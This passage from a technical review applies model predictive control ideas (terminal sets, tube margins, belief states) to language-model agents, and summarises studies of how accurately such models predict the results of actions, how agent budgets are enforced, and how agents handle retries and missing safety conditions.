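For the car on a dry road, the first round deletes distance 0 at speed 1, because the car cannot avoid hitting the wall in the next step. The second round deletes distance 2 at speed 2, since braking leads to the state just deleted and coasting is worse. The third round deletes distance 5 at speed 3, and the fourth deletes distance 9 at speed 4. A state survives two rounds exactly when a safe two-step plan exists from it. The planner without a terminal set was therefore using an unfinished list, on which distance 9 at speed 4 still counted as safe.

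Rawlings and colleagues avoid this danger by working outward from a terminal set. If the computer stops early, it has missed some safe states, but every state it has found is safe.

On the wet road, F contains two outcomes for each action of a moving car, one with a slide and one without. The elimination then gives larger stopping distances:

| Speed | Distance needed on a dry road | Distance needed on a wet road |
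|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 3 m | 5 m |
| 3 | 6 m | 9 m |
| 4 | 10 m | 14 m |

At 13 metres and speed 4, the car on the wet road is already unsafe, whatever the planner does. It would hit the wall only if it slid in all four braking steps. If slides were independent and each had a 10% probability, that would happen once in 10,000 attempts, which might satisfy a probabilistic guarantee. The worst-case method still rejects the state because a crash is possible. The proof no longer holds if F omits a possible outcome or if a disturbance falls outside W.

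### Planning without an exact terminal set

Good terminal sets are hard to compute, so several methods try to do without them. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) extend an N-step plan by a tail of further steps and multiply the tail's cost by a weight λ. They define a region Ω around the target in which the tail costs at most β before weighting, and assume that replanning from inside Ω keeps reducing this cost. Outside Ω, every step costs at least d. They prove that if the best plan is outside Ω after N steps, it was never inside Ω before, so its total cost must exceed Nd + λβ. A best plan that costs no more than this is therefore in Ω after N steps, without a terminal constraint to force it there.

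The guarantee holds only for starting states that pass this cost test, and the proof assumes an exact model. A larger λ lets more states pass. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, by Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, shows that a sufficiently long horizon can replace the terminal constraint for linear systems with convex constraints. The result covers any closed and bounded region strictly inside the set of states from which safety is possible.

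*Recursive feasibility without terminal constraints via parent–child MPC architecture* (Surma and Jamshidnejad, 2026) combines two planners. The "child" uses a detailed model over a short horizon and has no terminal constraint, but it must stay inside tubes that the "parent" calculates with a simpler model over a longer horizon. Despite the title, the parent still has a terminal constraint, which is easier to construct for the simpler model. In the paper's tests, this cut computing time by up to a factor of eight compared with standard tube MPC, and performance stayed within 3%.

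### When the planner finds no valid plan

A common remedy is to soften the constraints, so that the planner may exceed a limit by some amount ε but incurs a penalty that grows with ε. Rawlings and colleagues point out that a softened limit on the state can never leave the planner without a plan. At distance 2 and speed 2, a planner with softened constraints and a high enough penalty would brake, which is the best action left, but the car would still hit the wall at speed 1. Exceeding a limit may be acceptable for a temperature that can run slightly high for a while. Softening does little for a constraint such as keeping the last copy of a database, which cannot be violated slightly.

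Designers also soften the terminal constraint alone. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes this as a way to recover feasibility temporarily, in the hope that the planner can meet the constraint again later. If the penalty is too small, the car at 13 metres may coast because fast progress outweighs the penalty. If the penalty is proportional to ε and large enough, the planner meets the constraint exactly whenever it can, a property that Lunardi and colleagues use in one of their proofs. But once no plan can meet the constraint, the guarantee no longer holds.

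Another option is to keep following the last valid plan while the planner searches for a new one. Lunardi and colleagues prove that this can be safe even if the state cannot always stay in the terminal set, as long as the set meets a weaker condition on the state returning to it. However, the controller may have to act for up to N steps without correcting the plan, which can perform poorly in practice.

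Another method lets the robot abort its task. While the robot follows its last valid plan, a second processor calculates a route from the end of that plan to a standstill. If the planner hasn't found anything better by the time the old plan ends, the robot takes this route. For this to work, every state in the terminal set must have a safe route to a standstill, and the processor must find it before the old plan ends. The terminal set doesn't have to be invariant.

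That matters because a cautious approximation of an invariant set may not be invariant. Suppose an engineer removes from the car's terminal set every state within 2 metres of the wall. The state with distance 3 and speed 2 is still in the set, but both of its actions lead to distance 1, which is outside it. The usual proof no longer applies, but the abort method still works because the car can stop from every state in the smaller set. In simulations of a robot arm with six joints, Lunardi and colleagues found fewer constraint violations with their controllers than with existing methods. Their proofs, however, assume an exact model. A disturbance during the last valid plan could leave the arm in a different state from the one where the second processor planned to start the stop.

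## How accurately do language models predict the results of their actions?

Both tube MPC and the proofs of recursive feasibility need an error bound W, but nobody knows W for a language model that predicts the results of commands or web requests. Researchers have measured how often such predictions are wrong in text games, simulated shops, a board game and a betting market. In results from 2025 and 2026, the predictions range from nearly perfect to useless, depending largely on whether the model has trained on the environment and how much of the state it can see.

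### One step ahead

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the true record of a session and the agent's next action, and asked them to predict the text the environment would return. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was now finished. The first three models below saw three worked examples. The researchers fine-tuned the last, a small open model, in most cases on 40,000 or more recorded sessions from the environment.

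| Environment | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 67.1% | 61.9% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 49.4% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 44.3% | 40.4% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.9% | 66.1% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

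The small model beat the large ones in every environment, so among the models of 2025, training in the particular environment mattered more than general ability. The two scores near 100%, in ALFWorld and SciWorld, were also easier to achieve because the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. A company's agent working with two servers would have no such description of them.

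Exact matching can reject correct predictions, because several wordings can describe the same state. Counting shared words is too lenient, as *MEMWM* (2026) points out. Suppose the agent in the database migration predicts "Transfer complete, 0 records skipped" and the tool prints "Transfer complete, 9 records skipped". Four of the five words match, but the number determines whether deleting the old copy is safe. *MEMWM* therefore extracts facts from both texts, such as an object's location or a product's price, and compares those. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) instead proposes checking whether the agent would make the same decision after the predicted text as after the real one.

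Either measure is closer to what a planner needs, but a rare disaster can have little effect on the average in both. For the migration, a designer could score only the money spent and the condition of each copy, since those are the facts that appear in the constraints.

### When other people act too

In those five environments, nothing changes unless the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in settings where other people also act. One test uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and fixed rules then resolve all the orders together. The model is given the current board position and must predict the next board position.

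GPT-6-Sol predicted 40.5% of the boards exactly when given every player's orders, and GPT-6-Luna predicted 29.1%. Assuming that every order succeeds gave 51.1%. When the models saw only their own player's orders, as a real player would, their scores fell to 7.5% and 6.7%. Even when scored on individual units, GPT-6-Sol did only slightly better than a forecast that nothing moves.

A version of Qwen3-8B trained on 320,000 recorded moves predicted 93.8% of the boards when it knew all the orders, so it had largely learned the rules. Training helped little when the model knew only its own player's orders, when it predicted 24.4% of the boards. In the phases where units move and fight, the figures were 87.7% and 1.9%.

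GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna are the newest models in any of these studies, but they aren't OpenAI's strongest, and Ni and colleagues ran them with low reasoning effort. The best models of late 2026 would probably apply the rules of Diplomacy more accurately, but they would still have to guess the other six players' secret orders.

The second test, on the betting market Polymarket, was less extreme. The models had to predict whether a price would fall, rise or stay the same over the next hour, given one trader's orders. GPT-6-Sol was right 48.5% of the time, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B 60.2% and a conventional statistical model 61.4%.

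A company's servers resemble both tests, because other employees and scheduled jobs act on them too.

### From one step to twenty

All these scores come from predictions that start from the true state. A planner that looks several steps ahead has no true state after the first step, so each prediction becomes the input for the next. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, describe the effect with a simple formula. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a forecast of t steps is entirely correct with probability

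(1 − ε)^t.

At the fine-tuned model's accuracy in ALFWorld, a twenty-step forecast would be exact about 97% of the time. At its accuracy in WebShop, where it gets about four in five predictions right, the forecast would be exact less than 1% of the time. To be exact 99% of the time over twenty steps, the model could get only about one step in 2,000 wrong.

Schwoebel and colleagues tested a language model's predictions in small simulations of a software team, a shared orchard and a queue of patients. They gave the model the rules in words and had it predict one state after another. It made 24 forecasts of 20 steps each, and all of them contained errors. On average, the first error came at step 1.4 in the software simulation, step 2.0 in the queue and step 11.2 in the orchard. They also had a language model turn the same rules into programs, which got all 24 forecasts exactly right.

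The formula can be too optimistic when some steps are much harder than others. In five-step Diplomacy forecasts with all orders known, GPT-6-Sol predicted 57.2% of the fifth boards exactly when it received the true fourth board. If it were that accurate at every step, about 6% of its forecasts would be right at all five (0.572^5). When it had to build on its own predictions, it predicted 0.2% of the fifth boards exactly. GPT-6-Sol is right only about 10% of the time in phases in which units fight. Every five-step forecast in this test contains at least two such phases, which alone lower the chance of getting all five steps right to about 1%. When the other players' orders were hidden, no model predicted any fifth board exactly.

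How a model describes the next state also matters. A web page can contain thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but a click changes only a few elements, so some models predict only the changes. Li and colleagues report in their survey of text world models that describing only the changes works about as well as describing full pages for comparing actions over a short horizon, but gets worse fastest as the plan grows longer.

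A plan based on inexact predictions may still work. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had seven agents solve tasks in environments simulated by the fine-tuned Qwen model, then replayed their actions in the real environments. In ALFWorld, 59.2% of the replayed attempts succeeded, compared with 61.5% when the agents worked directly in the real environment. In WebShop, the figures were 20.1% and 30.2%. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, completed every TextWorld task in the simulation but only 69% on replay.

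A good score on long sequences can also overstate a model's accuracy. Schwoebel and colleagues built a lookup table from 10,000 recorded transitions and had it predict by finding the most similar past case. It got all eight twenty-step forecasts exactly right because the test sequences resembled the recorded ones. On questions chosen to test every branch of the rules, it was right only 30% of the time.

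### Planning with a faulty model

Schwoebel and colleagues test how these errors affect decisions by putting different world models inside the same kind of planner. The planner uses MPC to manage the true simulation of the software team for 12 steps. Its final score is the amount of work shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the technical debt (shortcuts the team will have to repair later).

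| Basis for choosing actions | Steps ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by a language model | 3 | 7.5 |
| The true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple rule without a world model | none | 5.0 |
| Random choice | none | 3.8 |
| Language model predicting each next state | 2 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead with the language model was worse than choosing actions at random. But when the software couldn't read the model's reply as a valid state, it assumed that the action would change nothing. The score of 0.0 therefore reflects both false predictions and badly formatted ones, and Schwoebel and colleagues did not record how many of each there were. They argue that, whichever caused the low score, planning through an unverified model was worse than not planning.

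That conclusion holds for the system tested, but it is weaker evidence about language models in general. If a planner sees "no change" after every action, it has no basis for choosing between them, and a stricter output format might have prevented much of the harm. The test also used a small model that runs on a laptop, in one simulated world, with one less step of lookahead than the program had.

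*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a poor world model can do harm. Without a world model, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini solved 49.3% of the ALFWorld tasks within five attempts. Two existing methods for adding a world model lowered this to 41.8% and 38.8%.

The Diplomacy study also found that plans succeeded much more often in the language model's simulation than in the real game. Ni and colleagues took 500 starting positions and had a program that imitates human players choose one player's orders for ten phases. The player succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories that count in the game, as it started with. When GPT-6-Sol simulated the whole game, including the other players' moves, the player succeeded 83.6% of the time. When the researchers replayed the same orders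 in the real game engine, against opponents that responded to the actual board, the success rate was 39.8%. The same program playing directly in the engine succeeded 65.0% of the time.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was just as overoptimistic, with 82.8% inside the model and 42.2% on replay. When it was given every player's orders instead of predicting them, the gap shrank to 5 points (55.6% against 50.6%), and for GPT-6-Sol it disappeared. The simulated opponents were apparently easier to beat than the real ones. Part of the drop on replay also came from following a fixed list of orders without checking the board, which an agent that replans would not do.

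### Why the chosen plan is worse than it looks

A planner compares several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score, which adds a second source of optimism even if the model's errors average zero. The program in that test did not choose among plans this way.

Ni and colleagues tested an agent that used a language model to choose its orders. In each movement phase, the model predicted the board after each of up to 32 candidate sets of orders, and the agent chose the set with the best predicted result. When the other players' orders were hidden, adding candidates raised the predicted gain but not the gain in the real engine. When those orders were known, choosing among ten candidates with the same model worked almost as well as choosing with the engine.

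Suppose a model scores 100 equally good plans, each with an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The median overestimate is about 2.46 standard deviations, because each error has a 99.31% chance of being below that level, and the chance that all 100 are below it is 0.9931^100, or about 0.5. The average overestimate is about 0.6 standard deviations with two plans, 1.5 with ten, and 3.2 with 1,000.

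In the migration, suppose that each of 100 plans would really cost $480 and that the model's cost estimates have a standard deviation of $20. The plan that looks cheapest will then have a predicted cost of about $430. The company will believe it is $70 under its $500 budget when it is only $20 under, and the error is this large because the search compared so many plans. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost therefore favors plans whose costs its model has underestimated, even though nobody designed it to do so.

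Comparing plans is still worthwhile when their true values differ. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, on average half of the top-ranked plan's estimated lead over a typical plan is real and half is error. Errors that all plans share don't affect the choice. For example, an outdated storage price that shifts every estimate by the same amount leaves the plans' order unchanged.

The same effect can turn a small error rate into a large risk when the model checks plans against a constraint. Suppose ten of the 100 plans would destroy the last copy of the database, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly classifying each of them as safe. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Plans that skip the last check and delete the old copy early are also likely to be the cheapest, so the planner would choose one of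 them whenever it passed. A planner using a model that misclassifies an average of only one plan in 200 could therefore destroy the data in about two out of five migrations.

Some of the error is noise. Ni and colleagues sent GPT-6-Sol 17 groups of identical questions about the effect of changing a player's orders, using the setting that should give the most repeatable answers. The model predicted the same changes every time a question was repeated in only 3 of the groups. Two candidate actions may therefore receive different scores even if their real effects are identical.

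An average error over typical actions is a poor guide to the error of the plan the planner chooses, because that plan is not typical. A true worst-case bound avoids this problem, because if W contains the error for every action in every state, it also contains the error of the chosen plan, however many plans the planner compared.

### What makes the predictions better

Memory of real results helps a great deal. Zhang and colleagues let the world model keep a record of what each action had actually done. Before a new prediction, it retrieves the five past cases with the most similar actions. It also collects general rules, which a language model writes after comparing wrong predictions with the real results. With this memory, Gemma-4-26B's exact matches rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, the recorded cases alone gave 47.2% and the written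 rules alone only 7.5%. (Li and colleagues' much higher scores for models without memory came from a test that supplied the full starting state.)

The better predictions had much less effect on the agent's success. Clearing the memory before each new session reduced exact matches in ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%, but clearing it before each new task lowered the agent's success rate by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues explain that a wrong forecast matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct after seeing the result. The agent also had five attempts at each task, which the migration would not allow, and it kept its memory between attempts.

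*MEMWM* also adds a memory that stores facts about the state and rules about how it changes. Its headline improvement of 206% is the increase in factual accuracy from 0.286, for a weakly trained model, to 0.876. The same model with better training but no memory already reached 0.848. Memory helped more in WebShop, where it raised accuracy from 0.664 to 0.799. An agent running on Qwen3-8B solved 55.6% of ALFWorld tasks with the memory-based world model and 51.4% with a simpler one.

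Zhang and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful forecasts. Their system calculates the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its forecast, and hides the forecast from the agent if that average is below a threshold. For Gemma, this raised success rates by about 2 percentage points in ALFWorld and 3 in ScienceWorld. For GPT-5.4-mini, it mostly reversed the harm done by unfiltered forecasts, which had lowered one ALFWorld score from 49.3% to 43.3%. Filtering raised that score to 50.8%. In two of the four comparisons, GPT-5.4-mini still did better without a world model.

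A language model can assign a high probability to a forecast because its wording is common, even when the outcome is unlikely. For example, it may rate "Transfer complete" as probable when the transfer is about to fail. Training can make this worse. *Internalizing the Future* found that agents trained only on examples of written forecasts learned to produce convincing ones with little predictive value. When the filter hides a forecast, the agent still acts without it, whereas a safety system would have to choose a safe action.

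Neither memory nor filtering puts a bound on how wrong a prediction can be. With memory, nearly half of Gemma's predictions still did not match the actual results.

World models written as programs come closer to predicting results accurately. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a world model in Python from recorded sessions alone. The system replays the sessions, shows the language model where the program's predictions fail, and accepts a repair only if it reduces the errors on sessions set aside for checking. Across seven environments, an agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded in 76.4% of tasks on average, matching or exceeding agents that used a language model to look ahead. A variant that also memorized exact wordings predicted the text more accurately but led to worse decisions, which supports judging world models by more than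 how accurately they predict text.

If the rules are known, complete and correctly programmed, the program makes no errors in that part of the world, so W contains only zero there. Any of these conditions can fail. In Schwoebel and colleagues' tests, programs written by a small language model correctly answered every question with four interacting rules, but only 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. When the model had to infer the rules from recorded transitions, its programs were right 43% of the time. A larger model did no better, because the recordings didn't contain enough information to identify one of the rules.

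The automatic checks confirm that a program runs and respects stated conditions, such as a quantity never becoming negative, but not that it follows the right rules. With a very small language model, every program passed the checks although none was fully correct. Comparing several independently written programs worked better. Across 900 checks, disagreement with the majority identified every error without a false alarm. But this comparison can't detect an error that all the programs share, such as the same misreading of an ambiguous rule.

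Bai and colleagues' programs also predict only one outcome for each action. The elimination procedure for finite sets of states needs the set F(x, u) of all possible outcomes, including ones where the connection drops or a colleague edits the same file. A program that usually predicts the most likely outcome correctly doesn't provide that set.

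## What do tubes and safety margins mean when the state is files, accounts and text?

A bound on a model's error helps a tube planner only if the planner can turn it into a safety margin. That is easy when the state is a list of numbers, feedback shrinks the errors and the limits leave some room. A software agent's budget comes close enough to meeting these conditions for a margin to work. Many of the agent's other limits don't, so for those the planner has to replace the tube with a set of possible states.

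### Budgets and other countable limits

In the database migration, suppose each of the twenty steps has a predicted cost of $20 and a real cost within $5 of that. The plan needs $400 plus a margin of 20 × $5 = $100, which is exactly the company's $500 limit. If the first step costs $25, the most the bound allows, $475 remains. The other nineteen steps cost at most 19 × $25 = $475, so the agent can still finish within the limit. The same calculation works after every later step, so the plan is recursively feasible.

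This is a tube in one dimension. After i steps, total spending lies within $5i of the plan. Unlike the width of a tube with feedback, this width never levels off, because nothing pulls spending back toward the plan. Forty steps would need a margin of $200, and no fixed margin would cover a job with no end. If the agent has cheaper options, such as a slower transfer, it can create some feedback by using them after an expensive step.

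Now suppose the provider charges a $180 fee for moving data out of its network, which the model omits. If every step otherwise costs $20, the total is $580. If the fee is charged with the first step, the agent has $300 left for nineteen steps predicted to cost $380, so it at least learns early that the plan has failed. It gets no warning if the fee is charged with the last step.

Widening the bound to allow a $180 fee at every step would raise the worst case to 20 × $205 = $4,100, and the company would never start. If the designer knows that the provider charges the fee at most once, the worst case is $680. A useful bound therefore has to describe both how large each error can be and how errors can combine.

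The same arithmetic covers any countable resource the agent uses up, including running time, disk space and the number of requests a service permits per hour. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that limits an agent's tool calls, data transfers, processor time and memory. Before an operation starts, the system can reserve the largest amount the operation may use, then replace that reservation with the actual use once it ends. If nobody can establish what the operation did, and no better measurement exists, the system counts the full reservation as used.

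*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) applies reservations to the cost of language-model calls. Khan collected 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and wrote a program that refuses a call if a cautious estimate of its cost exceeds the money left. The program stayed within its limit in all 160 tests on live models with different randomness settings. But its default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost but delays each call by about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. The bound also fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

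Several agents can exceed a shared budget even if each one checks it. If they all read the balance before any of them spends, each may conclude that its next call fits within the budget. In Khan's test of this, an unprotected program exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while a version that let only one agent at a time update the balance never did.

Finding a credible worst case is the hard part. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a coding task generally cost twice as much as the cheapest run of the same task, and *TokenCast* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times. Agents' own estimates are not reliable enough to provide a worst case. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed records of unfinished tasks to five language models and asked each for a range that would contain the remaining cost. Even in the best of twenty combinations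 of model and task, only half of the ranges contained the true value. In all twenty, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated.

A countable margin can also mislead when the agent has few chances to correct its course, because it measures the distance to the limit but not what the agent's remaining actions can achieve. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines a shopping agent's margin as the budget minus the total in the cart. In the paper's test, the budget was $50 and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. A cart that is $30 over budget is recoverable only if its five most expensive items cost at least $30 together. One model removed the wrong items and was still over budget at checkout.

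### A limit with nothing to tighten

A planner can leave a safety margin on spending by holding it to $400 when the limit is $500. It can't add a margin like this to the statement "at least one verified copy exists", because the statement is either true or false.

The closest substitute is to count copies. If the plan must always keep two verified copies, one unexpected loss still leaves one. This protects against failures that destroy one copy at a time, such as a broken disk, but not against a mistaken command that deletes every file whose name matches a pattern, or the closure of an account that holds both copies. The company has to know which losses can happen together, just as it had to know how often the provider could charge the fee.

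Counting doesn't help with every constraint. If a password must never appear on a public page, the limit is already zero, so there is no stricter limit to plan for.

### Similar text, different results

A tube also needs a measure of distance between states under which a small error leaves the true state near the predicted one. Text has several such measures, such as the number of characters that differ, but none of them limits how much the effects of two similar commands can differ. On Linux, `chmod +w records.db` grants permission to change a file and `chmod -w records.db` removes it. Writing new records with `>>` adds them to the end of a file, while `>` replaces the file's contents with them.

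Embeddings don't solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, usually so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Deleting the old copy of the database is harmless if the new copy is complete and verified, but disastrous if the new copy is missing. The command is the same in both cases, so it has the same embedding, and the distance between commands can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

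Adding a description of the state to the command helps only if the description includes the relevant fact. Li and colleagues point out in their survey of text world models that an action rarely has only one correct next state when states are written as text, so two correct predictions can also be far apart.

The difficulty is older than language models. In *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, Dijkstra (1992) shows that some small changes to a computer's memory must have large effects if the memory is used efficiently. If changing one bit always moved the stored value by at most 1, no two values in an n-bit memory could be more than n apart, because changing at most n bits turns any content into any other. Yet n bits can store 2^n different values. With 32 bits, such a memory could represent only the whole numbers from 0 to 32. Ordinary binary notation covers those from 0 to about 4.3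 billion, but changing the leading bit moves the number by about 2.1 billion.

Despite Dijkstra's argument, a designer can still choose a useful distance for one task. *A theory of robust software synthesis* (Majumdar, Render and Tabuada, 2011) lets the designer define a distance between a program's states, and assumes that a disturbance moves the state at most γ away from where it should have gone. Its algorithms find a strategy that still brings the program within σγ of its goal, with σ as small as possible.

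For the migration, the distance between two states could be the number of batches that a server holds in one state but not in the other. A dropped transfer then causes an error of 1, and copying the batch again removes the error, much as feedback does in tube MPC. But deleting a batch from the old server also moves the state by 1, whether or not the new server has that batch. So a state where the records survive can be at distance 1 from a state where they are gone, and a tube of width 1 would contain both.

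Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, defend a numerical treatment in which the language model only adjusts the settings θ of a conventional controller. They treat a false output as an error δ in θ and assume that large errors are improbable. If the controller's action never changes by more than L times the change in θ, the error shifts the action by at most L‖δ‖, and existing stability theory can then apply. That limit on the controller's response is reasonable when the setting is a target temperature, but much harder to defend when it is the number of an operating mode, which is also on their list of settings, because modes 3 and 4 may do completely different things. Du and Chan call their result a design template rather than a theorem. A numerical representation learned from data would raise the same question of whether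 nearby points have similar outcomes.

### A tube made of possible states

A planner doesn't need a distance between states if it tracks every state the system might be in. Suppose the agent sends a command to copy the database and gets no reply before the timeout. The new copy may be complete, partial or absent. The agent keeps all three possibilities in a set B, rather than assuming the most likely one, and takes an action only if it is safe in all of them.

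| Next action | New copy complete | New copy partial | New copy absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the new copy | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Delete the old copy | Leaves only an unverified copy | Loses some records | Loses all records |

The set B serves as the tube because it contains the true state whatever happened to the command, though its members don't have to resemble one another. The rule that an action must be safe for every member replaces constraint tightening.

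After an action u, the agent updates B by replacing each state x in it with every state in F(x, u), the set of possible next states. After an observation, the agent removes from B every state that could not have produced what it saw.

Researchers in automated planning call B a *belief state*. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) uses belief states to find sequences of actions that reach a goal from every possible starting state, whatever each action does, without observing anything on the way. Such a sequence doesn't always exist. In an example from *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a robot must make sure that a window is locked, but knows only that it is closed. Flipping the lock would unlock the window if it was already locked, so the robot can succeed only by looking first and flipping the lock if necessary. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019)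 gives the general model for such plans. The model adds to F a list of the observations that each state can produce.

The elimination procedure for finding safe states also works for belief states, but the agent now needs a single action that is safe in every state it might be in. Suppose a database has two copies on separate servers, one copy is corrupt, and the agent doesn't know which. If it can afford to keep only one server, the belief state is unsafe, because cancelling either server might destroy the good copy. Each of the two possible states would be safe if the agent knew which one it was in, because it could then cancel the server with the corrupt copy. The belief state would therefore be safe if the agent could also pay for one check to identify that copy.

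Planning this way takes far more computation. Twenty states can form more than a million non-empty sets (2^20 − 1), and the elimination procedure may have to consider all of them. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that even verifying a plan is hard when the agent receives no observations.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) applies the rule to requests that time out, such as a request to publish a software release. If the agent looks for the release and doesn't find it, the request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have succeeded without the release showing up in the search yet. Repeating the request is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two. *RetryBench* therefore accepts a retry only if the evidence rules out those two cases, or if the agent reuses a valid *idempotency key*, a label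 that makes the service carry out repeated requests only once. It scores any other retry as unjustified, even if the retry happens to succeed.

Two of the three GPT-5.6 models in the main test, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. The third, Luna, used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". This sensitivity to wording is a good reason to enforce the rule in ordinary code where possible.

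### How the set grows and how checks shrink it

If each of ten copy commands can end in three ways, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories. If each command copies a different batch, these histories lead to 59,049 different states. The agent can represent all of these states by recording three possible results for each batch, or 30 entries in total, as long as the result of one command doesn't restrict the results of the others.

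Checking each batch before copying the next is better still, because the agent then never has more than three possibilities to consider. A single check at the end is much less informative if it reports only whether everything is complete, since a pass leaves one possible history but a failure leaves 59,048.

A check can rule out the true state if it misses a request that is still in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine language models on simulated business tasks, such as charging customers, and instructed them to perform every action exactly once. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six stronger models almost always found the result and created duplicates in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, they created duplicates in 56% of cases. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most careful of them, did so in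 25%.

Li proves that no amount of checking solves this without further information. Suppose an agent always repeats a failed request within ten minutes. If the original request is instead delayed by an hour, the agent sees the same evidence during those ten minutes as it would after a failure, so it repeats the request and both take effect. *ADF-EA* (2026) similarly proves that an agent in this position can't guarantee both completion and no duplicates.

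An agent that knows the maximum delay can wait longer than that before checking whether a request was executed. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly one execution in 99% of cases. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a program that waited an hour did so in only 84% of cases. The maximum delay is an error bound like W, and few services publish one. With idempotency keys, the agent doesn't need to know it. When Li changed the simulated services so that every non-repeatable request accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left out the key or changed it.

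The list of three outcomes for the database copy has the same gap, because the command may still be running. If the agent finds a partial copy and starts copying again, two commands may write to the same file. A fourth entry, "still copying", would make the agent wait for the first command to finish or stop it before trying again.

### Who writes the constraints and the list of outcomes

Somebody has to write down both what must not happen and what might happen. If the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, B may not contain the true state, and the agent may take an action that is safe in every state in B but unsafe in the true one. If a constraint is missing, the agent may predict the outcome perfectly and still do harm.

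In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing safety conditions. They wrote conditions for sixteen operations, such as deleting a file only if nothing refers to it. A database checked these conditions at the moment of each write, while another program changed the data. In 3,520 trials that tested only the written conditions, no unsafe write occurred. They then ran 20 trials for each of five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had just expired, and all 100 unsafe writes went through.

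Leaving out one condition sometimes does no harm until a second is also left out. When Zheng and colleagues removed the condition that the data must be intact, nothing unsafe got through, because a check for duplicate operations caught the same cases. When they removed that check too, the database accepted writes after operations that had only partly succeeded. An engineer who removed only one condition at a time would have judged the first one unnecessary.

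Adding the missing condition was not enough to repair an omission. To avoid deleting files with new references, Zheng and colleagues had the database check for references before each deletion. This stopped the deletion in all 100 trials in which the reference already existed, but in none of the 100 in which another program was adding it at that moment. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to wait for the same lock.

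A cruder rule is to refuse a write whenever the record has changed since the agent read it. This rule doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous changes, and it stopped three of the five unforeseen hazards. It missed the other two because those changes were in other tables. It also blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe, much as a tube planner rejects safe plans when its W is too large.

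The checks that shrink B need the same care. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, made an agent check whether an action had taken effect before repeating it. On a task that included sending a welcome message, this reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% at the highest fault rate. They had to write each check by hand for its task. A check that tested only whether an invoice record existed would pass even if the record had no amount.

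A constraint may also have to cover how the agent reached the final state. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the balance is right, but the agent has broken a rule against charging twice. To enforce that rule, the planner has to include past charges in the state.

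An agent can sometimes detect an omission when an observation contradicts every state in B and leaves the set empty. Any action then passes a check that it is safe in every state in B, because B contains no state in which it could be unsafe. Liu and colleagues therefore require the agent to treat an empty set as an error and never as permission to retry.

Majumdar and colleagues observe that listing all possible faults in advance can be tedious, if not impossible. Limiting the agent's permissions shortens the list. If its account can only read from the old server, none of its commands can delete the copy there, however wrong the language model is about the situation.

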